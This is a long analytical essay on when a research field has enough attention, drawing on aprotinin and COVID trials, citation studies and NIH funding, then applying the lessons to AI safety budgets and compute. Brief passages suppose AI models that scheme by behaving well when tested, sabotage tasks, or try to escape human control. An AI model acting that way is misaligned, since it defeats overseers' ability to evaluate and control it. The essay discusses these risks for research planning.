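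*Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) collected 50 reports that used the method. One concerned streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it reduced deaths. Researchers then ran another 25 trials with 34,542 patients, which hardly changed the estimate.

The best-known example is aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. Trials compared it with a placebo or no active treatment and recorded how many patients needed a blood transfusion. Researchers expressed the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a transfusion with the drug divided by the odds without it. The odds are the number of patients who have a transfusion divided by the number who don't. A ratio of 1 means that the drug makes no difference.

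The last column of this table shows what the ratios would mean if half of all patients needed a transfusion without the drug:

| Trials so far | Patients so far | Odds ratio | Patients on aprotinin who need a transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1987 | 22 | 0.03 | 3% |
| First 12, June 1992 | About 2,500 | 0.25 | 20% |
| All 64, June 2002 | Over 8,000 | 0.34 | 25% |

The first trial made the drug look extremely effective, but it had only 22 patients, too few to trust the result. Its 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values, ran from 0.00 to 0.56. After 12 trials the estimate was much steadier. If the next trial had included 100 patients and found no benefit, the combined ratio would have risen only from 0.25 to about 0.26, with each trial weighted by its number of patients.

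The estimate rose gradually to 0.34 over the next ten years, so the later trials showed that the benefit was a bit smaller than it had seemed. But the estimate's upper limit never went above 0.65, and no surgeon who wanted to avoid transfusions would have chosen differently because of the change.

The extra precision came from trials that about 5,500 people joined after June 1992. If half of them went without aprotinin, and the drug would have cut the share who needed blood from 50% to 25%, nearly 700 had a transfusion that it would have prevented.

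Researchers seem to have kept running aprotinin trials largely because they didn't look at earlier work. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin* reports that the share of relevant earlier trials researchers cited fell from a high of 33% to 10%. Only 7 of 44 later reports mentioned the largest trial, and none mentioned the systematic reviews of 1994 and 1997.

Publishing a review doesn't always stop unnecessary research. *Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020) describes a review from 2000 that questioned the need for more trials of ways to reduce pain from injections of propofol, an anaesthetic. Researchers ran another 136 trials, and the number per year didn't fall. Only 36% of them tested the treatment against the best existing one or included children, as the review had recommended.

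A count of papers would have been misleading here, since 52 of the 64 aprotinin trials came out after the main question was answered. Money and headcount would have been just as misleading, because they would have shown that the field was busy but not that most of the work was repetitive.

### What the aprotinin trials missed

The judgement that aprotinin had been studied enough turned out to be right about bleeding but wrong about safety. Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, looked at 52 studies that reviewers had combined to test whether the drug affected deaths. One wasn't a randomised trial. Of the other 51, only seven had set out to study deaths, and none was large enough to detect a difference.

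Small trials failed because they had too few patients. Suppose 4% of patients die with one drug and 6% with another. With 50 patients in each group, you would expect two deaths in one group and three in the other, which could easily be chance. A trial would need nearly 1,900 patients in each group to be likely to detect the difference.

A larger trial, BART, later compared aprotinin with two cheaper alternatives in 2,331 high-risk patients. *A comparison of aprotinin and lysine analogues in high-risk cardiac surgery* (2008) reports that the organisers stopped the trial early because more patients on aprotinin were dying. After 30 days, 6.0% of the aprotinin group had died, compared with 3.9% and 4.0% of the other groups. The manufacturer withdrew the drug.

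Rosén blamed too much confidence in small trials, and noted that large observational studies had already linked aprotinin to more deaths. David Henry, who led the review that Rosén criticised, replied that one purpose of combining trials is to study outcomes that no single trial was designed for. His updated review found more deaths with aprotinin than with the alternatives, but not more than with a placebo. He accepted that some deaths in small trials might have gone unreported.

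In 2012 the European Medicines Agency found problems with how BART had been run, including how doctors had used and monitored blood thinners. It judged the results unreliable and recommended allowing aprotinin again for a narrower group of heart bypass patients. *Putting the record straight on aprotinin as safe and effective* (2012) combined the trials again, with BART included, and its results favoured the drug.

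After 64 trials, it was clear that aprotinin reduced bleeding, but experts could still disagree about whether it killed patients. Although the field was crowded, it had neglected the risk of death. There were too many trials of bleeding, which was common and easy to measure, and too few of death, which was rare but mattered more.

Even for a common outcome, it is hard to tell at the time whether the answer has settled. Clarke and colleagues cite an analysis of 65 sets of trials in which it typically took four studies to get within 10% of the final estimate, but the analysis gave no way to tell in advance which estimates would move again. Early trials also tend to exaggerate benefits, and recalculating the average after every trial creates more chances to mistake luck for a real effect.

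A series of small trials can also go on for decades without settling a question. Researchers ran 16 of them over 23 years to find out whether steroids help people with brain injuries. A very large trial eventually showed that the treatment increased deaths.

### Which of these tests would work for AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk has nothing like the asteroid catalogue. Its lists of open problems are too vague to give a percentage, and nobody knows how many dangers are missing from them. But the re-detection method could work for some narrow questions. Suppose two teams search independently for jailbreaks, each finds 100, and 20 are found by both. If all jailbreaks were equally easy to find, there would be about 500 in total, and the teams would have found 180 of them, or 36%. Anthropic's comparison of its automated search with its bug bounty may already have produced the data for an estimate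 like this.

The result would probably be too optimistic, since two teams are most likely to overlap on the behaviours that are easiest to find. Astronomers have the same problem, but they have some evidence about what they are missing. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that undiscovered asteroids probably have orbits like those of known ones, apart from any that come from other solar systems. Nobody can say the same about a model's undiscovered behaviours. Unlike an asteroid, a scheming model might avoid discovery by behaving well whenever it detected a test. New models also bring new behaviours, so the total would change during the count.

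Burden is even harder to estimate for AI risk. Health agencies can count people who are ill or have died, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. An estimate may still be possible. Astronomers calculate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, even though none has caused a global disaster in recorded history. Their published estimates for objects over 140 metres have ranged from about 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, but several recent ones fall between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 11,000. They were able to narrow the range by observing asteroids and calculating their orbits. Estimates of AI risk depend much more on judgement, and people who have studied the same evidence still disagree enormously.

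A combined estimate needs many studies of the same question in comparable conditions. AI safety has a few questions that might qualify, such as how much a particular kind of training reduces a model's success at deception in standard tests. A shared running average could show when another paper on the same method would be pointless. It would help only if researchers agreed on the tests and others checked the results. It might also have to start again with each new generation of models, because models changed far more between 2022 and 2026 than heart patients did between 1992 and 2002.

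The aprotinin trials also suggest that AI risk researchers could settle easy questions many times over while missing rare dangers. It is easy to measure how often a chatbot refuses a harmful request, but most tests would miss a model that tries to escape human control once in 100,000 tasks, just as most of the small trials were bound to miss a difference in deaths. Even if 1,000 tests found no such attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330.

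The easiest test to borrow is G-FINDER's, which here would mean checking whether companies would pay for the work without any concern for catastrophe. They probably would pay for work on reliability, but less readily for work on problems that don't yet trouble their customers. As with pneumonia, someone would have to apply the test to each research topic separately.

A committee could do this now, using companies' published work and what their safety staff told it about internal spending. The committee would probably remove some topics from the list as products came to depend on them, and add others. The test would show where the market is likely to fall short, but not how much money or how many people the remaining topics need.

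## What happens when a field fills up and its problem remains?

In the aprotinin trials, many researchers worked on an easy question while a more important one went unanswered. Whole fields can get stuck in similar ways, even when they have plenty of money, people and papers.

### When papers compete for attention

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations they received. The papers came from Web of Science, a database that sorts research into 241 subjects. For each subject and year, Chu and Evans compared the number of new papers with the pattern of citations.

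"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) gives two reasons to expect large fields to get stuck. The first is that researchers who can't keep up with new work judge it by how it relates to famous papers, so authors stay close to those papers. The second is that new ideas arrive so fast that they compete with each other, and none gets enough attention to spread through the whole field.

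The results fitted both predictions:

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's top-50 list and the next | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | – | Under 1 year |
| New papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| New papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

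A correlation of 1 would mean that the 50 most-cited papers stayed in the same order. The times in the second row cover only papers from 1980 that reached the top 0.1%. In the largest fields, papers got there almost at once or not at all, which suggests that readers weren't gradually discovering good work through other papers' references.

Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the bottom half's share had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

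Fields tend to grow as they age, so age could explain some of this. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for the calendar year. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Growing from 1,000 papers to 100,000, or two tenfold increases, would add 0.18. The correlations in the table differ by 0.49, so size alone may account for little more than a third of the gap.

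The figures on disruption are weaker evidence. A paper counts as disruptive if most of the later papers that cite it don't also cite its sources. Suppose ten later papers cite a study but none of its sources, and five cite both the study and one of its sources. If authors start writing longer reference lists, and four of the ten add one of those sources, the split becomes six to nine. The study then looks less disruptive, although it is just as original.

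Citations also don't measure progress directly. A 1976 paper describing a way to measure tiny quantities of protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, but Chu and Evans accept that nobody would call the field stagnant. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with over fifty years' experience responded to their study with similar unease about how research culture had changed, but this is a personal impression and doesn't test their explanation.

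### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used measures closer to progress itself. They divided growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers was estimated by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, so a company that buys expensive equipment appears to have more researchers even if it hires nobody.

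Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The growth rate has stayed roughly the same, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, halving about every ten years over four decades. They also found falling research productivity in a range of other industries, products and firms.

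The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a short comment on the study, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice greatly affects measured research productivity. Suppose a chip's transistor count starts at 2,000 and doubles 20 times, to about 2.1 billion. The first doubling added 2,000 transistors, and the next will add about 2.1 billion. Even if the next doubling takes 18 times as many researchers as the first, each researcher will add about 58,000 times as many transistors.

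A company can't use either calculation alone to decide whether to hire another researcher, because the return also depends on how much each doubling is worth. If customers value every doubling equally, the return per researcher has fallen by about 94%. But if the market has grown a hundredfold and each doubling is worth 100 times as much, the return has risen more than fivefold. Chips also kept improving because companies kept hiring, and falling productivity slows progress only if the number of researchers doesn't grow fast enough to offset it.

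The same applies to AI risk, where greater danger could make each result worth more even if researchers produce fewer. But nobody can calculate a ratio like the one for chips, because safety has no equivalent of a transistor count. The later *Estimating Idea Production* reports difficulty estimating returns even for software.

### After the NIH budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled NIH's budget from nearly $14 billion to about $27 billion. After that the budget grew more slowly than the cost of research.

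Universities had used the boom to hire scientists, train students and build laboratories, and all of these needed grants after the growth stopped. NIH received about 24,000 applications for research project grants in 1998, 35,000 in 2003 and 46,000 in 2006. The success rate was around 30% in both 1998 and 2003, but only 20% in 2006.

These figures imply that the number of awards fell from about 10,500 in 2003 to 9,200 in 2006. If applications had stayed at 35,000, the success rate would have fallen only to 26%. Extra applications therefore account for more than half of the fall in the success rate. Some scientists probably applied more often because their chances had worsened, so the number who went unfunded rose by less than the number of rejections.

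A funder can also have much less money for new grants even if its budget isn't cut, because most of the budget is already committed to earlier grants. Suppose an agency makes four-year grants with equal yearly payments, and its budget has been growing by 15% a year. If the budget then stays flat for a year, the agency can pay for new grants only with money from those that have just ended. It made those grants when its budget was much smaller, so the number of new grants falls by 34%. NIH's decline was more gradual, partly because its budget still rose slightly.

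Young scientists gained little lasting advantage from the boom. On average, scientists won their first major NIH grant in their early 40s both before and after it. Training also takes so long that many people who entered during the boom were looking for grants after it ended. Someone who started a six-year PhD in 2000 and then trained for four more years would have been ready to lead a laboratory in 2010.

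NIH's success rate fell because applications grew faster than awards, which can happen even when there is still excellent research to fund. AI safety could go through the same cycle if organisations hire based on the $1.8 billion that donors are expected to give in 2026 and donations then level off. Recipients of FTX money went through a more sudden version of this in 2022.

### Hundreds of thousands of scientists, few useful trials

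COVID-19 drew in researchers far faster than NIH's extra billions had. In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) searched Scopus and found 210,183 publications on the disease by 720,801 different authors as of August 2021. Half of them had published at least five full papers in their careers, and 23,520 were in the top 2% of their subfield by a citation-based measure. Specialists from all 174 scientific subfields had published on COVID-19.

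An author may have spent only a week on one paper, so author counts aren't full-time equivalents. Still, it would be hard to call the disease neglected. The number of authors grew much faster than it had for HIV, Ebola or Zika.

Doctors urgently needed to know which treatments worked, but most early trials had little chance of showing this. Janet Woodcock led the treatment side of Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up work on vaccines and drugs, and later became acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2021 she and Kevin Bugin, a colleague on the programme, published an assessment of treatment trials around the world.

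*Re-evaluating clinical trials to ensure their effective progress* (Woodcock, 2021) summarised findings that the vast majority of trials weren't designed to produce results doctors could act on. Too few trials randomly assigned patients to treatments, too many were too small, and many tested similar treatments in similar patients. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 should force soul searching over fragmented US clinical trials system* quotes Woodcock's estimate that only about 6% of trial arms (groups of patients who all receive the same treatment) would yield useful data.

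Within weeks, it was clear that many COVID-19 trials would be too small. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* covers every trial registered by 3 April 2020. Half of the randomised trials planned for about 134 patients or fewer per arm. If 20% of patients die without a drug and the drug prevents a quarter of those deaths, a trial needs 906 patients per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. With 134 per arm, the chance is about 19%.

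Later reviews found much the same. According to *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials*, the median drug trial aimed for 100 participants in total. Of the trials whose main outcome was death, only three were large enough to detect a halving of the death rate. That calculation assumed that 2% of patients would die without treatment, which is low for people in hospital and raises the number of participants a trial needs. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* cites a separate analysis of 200 randomised trials in the United States, which found that late-phase trials of common treatments had less than a 25% chance of detecting a 20% cut in deaths.

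A more generous estimate comes from *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, which judged whether trials were well designed, feasible and not duplicates of others. It found that 29.9% of early trials on a large American registry met all three conditions. In each assessment, most of the research failed. The gap between 6% and 30% isn't surprising, since the assessments used different tests and the first figure is for arms worldwide, while the second is for trials on one registry.

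The small trials also hindered better ones. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), a summary of a workshop held for the FDA, describes how larger, well-designed trials often started after others had used up the available patients and clinical staff. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* (Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues, 2020) had warned early on that similar trials running in parallel could leave each other short of participants. When patients and staff are scarce, another small trial may do harm by delaying the trial that would have settled the question.

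Woodcock called the situation "starvation in the midst of plenty". Major hospitals competed for patients while people who fell ill elsewhere had no trial to join.

Britain's RECOVERY trial avoided much of this waste. In 14 months it enrolled almost 40,000 people at more than 180 sites and tested more potential treatments than any other trial in the world, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Treatments for COVID-19*. Martin Landray, one of its leaders, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Envisioning a Transformed Clinical Trials Enterprise for 2030* (2022) that a single drug was unlikely to cure everyone quickly, so researchers had to randomise very large numbers of patients to find treatments with modest benefits.

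In the RECOVERY trial, 22.9% of hospital patients with Covid who received dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who received only the usual care. In a trial with 134 patients in each arm, you would expect 31 deaths with the drug and 34 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

RECOVERY was a platform trial, which tested several treatments under one shared plan. In *Transformation of the Clinical Trial Enterprise*, Stern and Trusheim (2024) drew on published research and interviews with 24 experts. They concluded that platform trials had worked well for COVID-19 drugs, but that some were much faster and more efficient than others. The United States also had less unified medical records and did less research as part of ordinary care than countries such as Britain and Israel, so it had to rely on their evidence, a problem that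 adding researchers wouldn't have fixed.

The rush was only one reason for the poor trials. Hutchinson, Moyer and colleagues (2022) note in *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice* that earlier studies had found problems with the design, conduct and reporting of trials in ordinary times too. So the share of useful trials during the pandemic should be compared with the usual share, not with 100%.

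### Ignored genes in a crowded field

About 20,000 human genes code for proteins, and biomedical research concentrates on a minority of them. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it was possible to predict which ones. A small set of chemical, physical and biological properties explained much of the difference in attention. When the researchers added what was known about related genes in laboratory organisms, they could accurately predict how many papers a human gene had, when the first one appeared and how much NIH funding it received. They could also predict whether anyone had developed drugs against disease-linked genes.

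Genes that were easy to study with older methods may therefore still attract most of the work. The predictions don't prove that scientists are choosing badly, because the same property can make a gene both easier to study and more important. For instance, a gene that is active in most tissues is easier to detect, and a fault in it may do more harm.

Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays* found that these experiments often produce evidence that little-studied genes might matter, but researchers tend to drop those genes when they summarise and write up their results. Later studies then stay with the familiar genes as well.

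Researchers kept favoring familiar genes even when a new disease appeared. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that genes flagged by genome-wide studies of the infection had received little attention unless scientists had already studied them heavily before the pandemic. The study was done early, when the importance of each gene was still unclear and some follow-up work may not have been published. But by then, hundreds of thousands of new authors had not spread out over the most promising genes.

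AI safety researchers have the same incentive to study what is easy. A student can test jailbreaks on a freely available model in an afternoon, whereas studying how a company's agents behave over months of real use requires access that few outsiders have. Adding students would probably produce many more jailbreak papers but hardly any additional long-term studies.

### Warning signs that can be measured

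Five signs from these cases could indicate that a field is absorbing effort without getting much closer to solving its problem. Each also has a harmless explanation that an analyst would need to rule out.

| Sign | What to measure | Harmless explanation | Data for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated citations | Share of citations going to the top 1% of papers, and turnover in the top 50 | Everyone uses the same good method or dataset | Missing |
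| Duplicate studies | Share of new studies that repeat a settled question | The field needed a replication | Missing |
| Studies that can't answer their question | Share that pass a fixed test of size and design | The work was meant to be exploratory | Very little |
| Falling success rates | Share of eligible people or projects that get funding each year | The same people apply more often | No consistent series |
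| Untouched subareas | Important topics with almost no work | Researchers publish that work elsewhere | Partial |

The clearest check available for 2025 and 2026 is whether some subareas remain untouched. In the three-conference tracker, four of 17 topics contain 73% of safety papers since 2019, and five topics have fewer than ten papers each. As with genes, the field is growing rapidly while some areas have almost no papers. But much of the work on topics such as control never appears at conferences, so the gaps may be smaller than they look.

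Success rates are harder to interpret. A low rate can occur even in a tiny field, as in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute funded about 12% of the teams that applied. MATS now accepts 4% to 7% of its applicants, but the two figures don't form a trend because one is for research grants and the other is for training places. A useful series would cover one programme over several years, count each person once and include only applications judged against the same standard.

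Nobody appears to have measured how concentrated citations are in AI safety, and the field's size is only a rough guide. Silva's count of 1,282 papers in 2025 would place it near the small end of Chu and Evans's table, where the list of top papers still changes a lot from year to year. ETO's broader definition, which gives roughly 9,400 articles a year, would place it in the middle. Either comparison could be too optimistic, because safety researchers also have to keep up with the rest of AI research, which ETO puts at over 300,000 articles a year. The tracker's developers have suggested studying citations between safety papers, and their list of papers would be a good starting point.

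An audit of duplication could be fairly small. Reviewers could take 100 recent papers on one question, such as whether a certain kind of training reduces deception, and check how many cite the best earlier test and how many would have changed the answer. They would need to count deliberate replications separately, since AI safety probably has too few of those.

Researchers should also be able to calculate whether a safety study is large enough, as was possible for the COVID-19 trials. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000, and researchers want to know whether a new training method halves that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, they would have to run about 47,000 tasks with the old model and as many with the new one. With only 500 tasks each, at least one of the models would probably commit no sabotage. Computer tasks are much easier to find than patients, so researchers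 could often fix this by running more of them, provided they calculated the required number before starting.

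## How much attention would be enough?

Whether a staff of 1,100 or a budget of $1.8 billion is enough depends on how big the risk is, how far research can lower it, and how soon. If a problem needs 10,000 researcher-years of work, 1,000 people are enough when they have ten years but not when they have two.

### Jones's model of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a society should spend to make extinction from AI less likely. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years. They then face a single risk of extinction, which is lower the more they have spent on safety.

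Each extra dollar of safety spending removes less risk than the one before, and each dollar of lost consumption hurts more. The best share to spend, s, is the one at which the gain from another dollar equals the loss:

e^(αs) = α × φ × δ₀ × β × V × (1 − s)²

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the part of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, and β discounts V because the benefit comes later. The last term reflects that giving up consumption hurts more as people give up more of it.

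Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of it avoidable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, which makes α 6.93 over a decade. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Jones lowers this to 135 years, because people will have less of their lives left when the risk arrives, and sets β at 0.904. The equation becomes:

e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ₀ × (1 − s)²

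With a 1% risk, s comes to 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%.

This result fails a simple check, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. By Jones's own figures, removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth only 0.6 years of income, and the spending would remove just two thirds of it. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones values life in years of consumption, but the equation includes only one year of a ten-year sacrifice. Including all ten years divides 423 by ten and changes the answer a great deal:

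| Risk without spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The last two rows matter because a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, produced median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even in the bottom row, more than half of the risk would remain after that spending, because the model assumes half of it is unavoidable.

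A rule from information security also suggests that 15.8% is too high for a 1% risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's result that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. With Jones's inputs, the expected loss from a 1% risk is 1.2 years of consumption, so the ceiling would be about 4.5% of income a year for ten years, and the best amount could be far lower.

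A 1% risk may still deserve attention despite the zeros in the table. With the correction, the first dollar spent on that risk buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so modest changes to the inputs can make spending worthwhile. If spending a year's GDP removed 90% of the avoidable risk instead of 50%, the best share would be 1.4%. It would be 2.7% under Jones's alternative assumption that people also care about one future generation.

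The shape of the returns curve matters even more. In Jones's model, if a society already spent 1% of GDP on safety, another dollar would still do 93% as much good as the first. If returns are closer to logarithmic, the first few billion dollars do far more good than the rest, and could be well worth spending even if spending 1% of GDP isn't.

### What present spending has to achieve

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The $1.8 billion expected from donors in 2026 is about 1/170 of that $310 billion. At $250,000 per person, $310 billion would pay for 1.2 million people, far more than a field of about 1,100 could absorb. But not all spending to reduce the risk has to go to research. Jones compares such spending with the nearly 4% of GDP that the United States lost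 during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly by limiting economic activity. Slowing AI development would also have a cost in lost GDP.

A break-even calculation doesn't require guessing what spending a year's GDP would achieve. If each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, spending $1.8 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 2 million. Spending $310 billion would have to lower it by about 1 in 11,000. Nobody can measure changes this small, so people who agree about the size of the risk can still disagree about the right budget.

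Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a higher figure because they ask what society should give up to eliminate the risk of catastrophe entirely, which no research programme can promise to do. They calculate that even on the low estimate of risk they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year.

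### Gan's model of computing power

Inside an AI company, the scarce resource may be computing power (compute). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the 18 months between full automation of coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety 5% and customers 45%.

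Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later moment. Gan adds the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard, H, and converts it into a chance of catastrophe:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A regulator then shifts compute from customers to safety research, provided that customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their services during the period. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial chance is lower. A constant safety share of 14.8% takes as much value from customers but only lowers the 75% chance to 58%, because knowledge gained early can reduce more of the danger.

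In both cases the extra research roughly halves H. The starting risk and, in effect, the productivity of safety research are both inputs. The 75% starting risk comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gave it "for the sake of example" along with a guess that strict safety rules could reduce it to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk that much.

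Gan makes other optimistic assumptions too, including that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute it gets. Knowledge is also assumed not to go out of date as models improve, and the danger is assumed to end after 18 months. When Gan tested a fixed rule in a version where the danger continued, the chance of catastrophe was 99%.

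The model also doesn't identify a point at which safety has enough compute, because Gan sets the limit on customers' losses in advance. It does show diminishing returns. If customers can lose up to 34.5% of the value of their services and the regulator can also cut capability research, the risk falls from 75% to 34%. The first 11.5% accounts for 24 percentage points of that drop. Doubling the limit to 69.1% lowers the risk by only 13 more points, to 21%.

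### Target shares and comparable projects

Several proposals set a target without a model of this kind. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. If capability research cost $200 billion a year, safety would need another $100 billion to make up a third of the total. The one-third target is based on a view about priorities, and showing that the last of those billions would do any good would require evidence about returns.

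AI Futures Project suggests that companies eventually devote at least 25% of their compute to safety and 70% to customers, leaving 5% for capability research. Part of its reason is that compute taken away from capability research has to go somewhere, and some safety research needs a lot of it. Companies would have to publish the results of their safety work, so they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused it, and would rise only if the work seemed to be making AI safer.

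Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, so safety's share of the company's total compute was even lower. That is far below 25%, but Gan's best schedule also keeps safety at 5% for half of the rise in capability. If early work is worth much more than late work, a fixed percentage will be too low at first and too high later. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* instead proposes giving companies incentives to move resources into safety, societal resilience or wider use of existing AI once automated AI research passes a set risk threshold.

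Another approach is to compare AI safety with large scientific projects. A comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, 3,000 on site at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. The figures are ones ChatGPT found online. The commenter concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. By that standard, AI safety would need to be about two or three times its 2025 size.

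The list also includes the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, and Newton's law of gravitation, with one. It is hard to know which is most like AI safety. People also tend to choose projects that succeeded, and most of these had a clear goal, such as a complete genome. Another commenter argued for aiming high because too few people would be much worse than too many.

Safety-critical industries judge whether they have done enough by how much risk remains. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour. An example from the AI Futures Project would allow each leading AI company about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover, which is roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit when converted to an hourly rate. The project admits that this is "enormously high" but doubts that companies could easily do better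 during very rapid progress.

A limit on risk is closer to what people care about than a budget is, since a company can't meet it just by spending money. But AI assessors would lack the decades of failure data that aviation regulators have, so they would have to rely heavily on judgement, under pressure from the companies they assess.

### The case that the area has too much attention

Some critics think the risk is too small or speculative to justify special spending. Jones's model supports them if they are right about the numbers, since the best amount to spend is zero below a certain level of risk. It was also zero in a third of Jones's 10 million simulations, even before any correction for the missing years of cost.

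Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reply that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even by the standard cost-benefit analysis they use elsewhere. They think arguments based on the value of all future generations go too far, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Their cost-benefit argument works against critics who reject appeals to future generations, but not against those who think research would barely change the risk.

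In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative but expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience could include keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack.

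Their argument is about balance, so it could be right even if alignment research also needs more money. They have a stake in the answer, because they were announcing a new research organisation that will study these questions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI could bring far greater changes than the comparison allows. People's reasons for liking a view aren't evidence against it, but the second point is stronger, because resilience built for slow change might fail if change were fast.

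Silva makes a different objection, that the prevailing definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, Silva argues that the field treats the interests of a wealthy white elite as those of humanity and classes harm to Black people as mere bias. Most AI companies' safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons and loss of control but none for racial discrimination. Safety measures can also do harm, such as when filters for toxic language wrongly flag African American English, but researchers usually publish such findings as ethics rather than safety research.

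Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that other issues will cease to matter once we are all extinct. This is true, but a donor also has to consider how likely extinction is and how much the money would reduce the risk. Spending that reliably stops a hospital's software from overlooking Black patients could do more good than another safety paper that changes nothing.

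Silva's evidence shows that safety papers almost never discuss racial harm, but not that they have displaced research on it. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, slightly faster than accepted papers as a whole. Politicians may still have shifted their attention. Since Silva also found very few papers on the most catastrophic risks, both subjects could need more work.

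Cutting catastrophic risk research wouldn't necessarily help other causes. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers overlook addiction to chatbots and loss of skills because those harms are hard to detect and companies have little financial reason to prevent them. Both obstacles would remain if donors stopped funding work on loss of control.

### When more research would no longer change a decision

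The value-of-information rule offers another definition of enough. Under this rule, people should stop adding research when they expect that further findings would not change a decision, or would improve the decision by less than the research costs.

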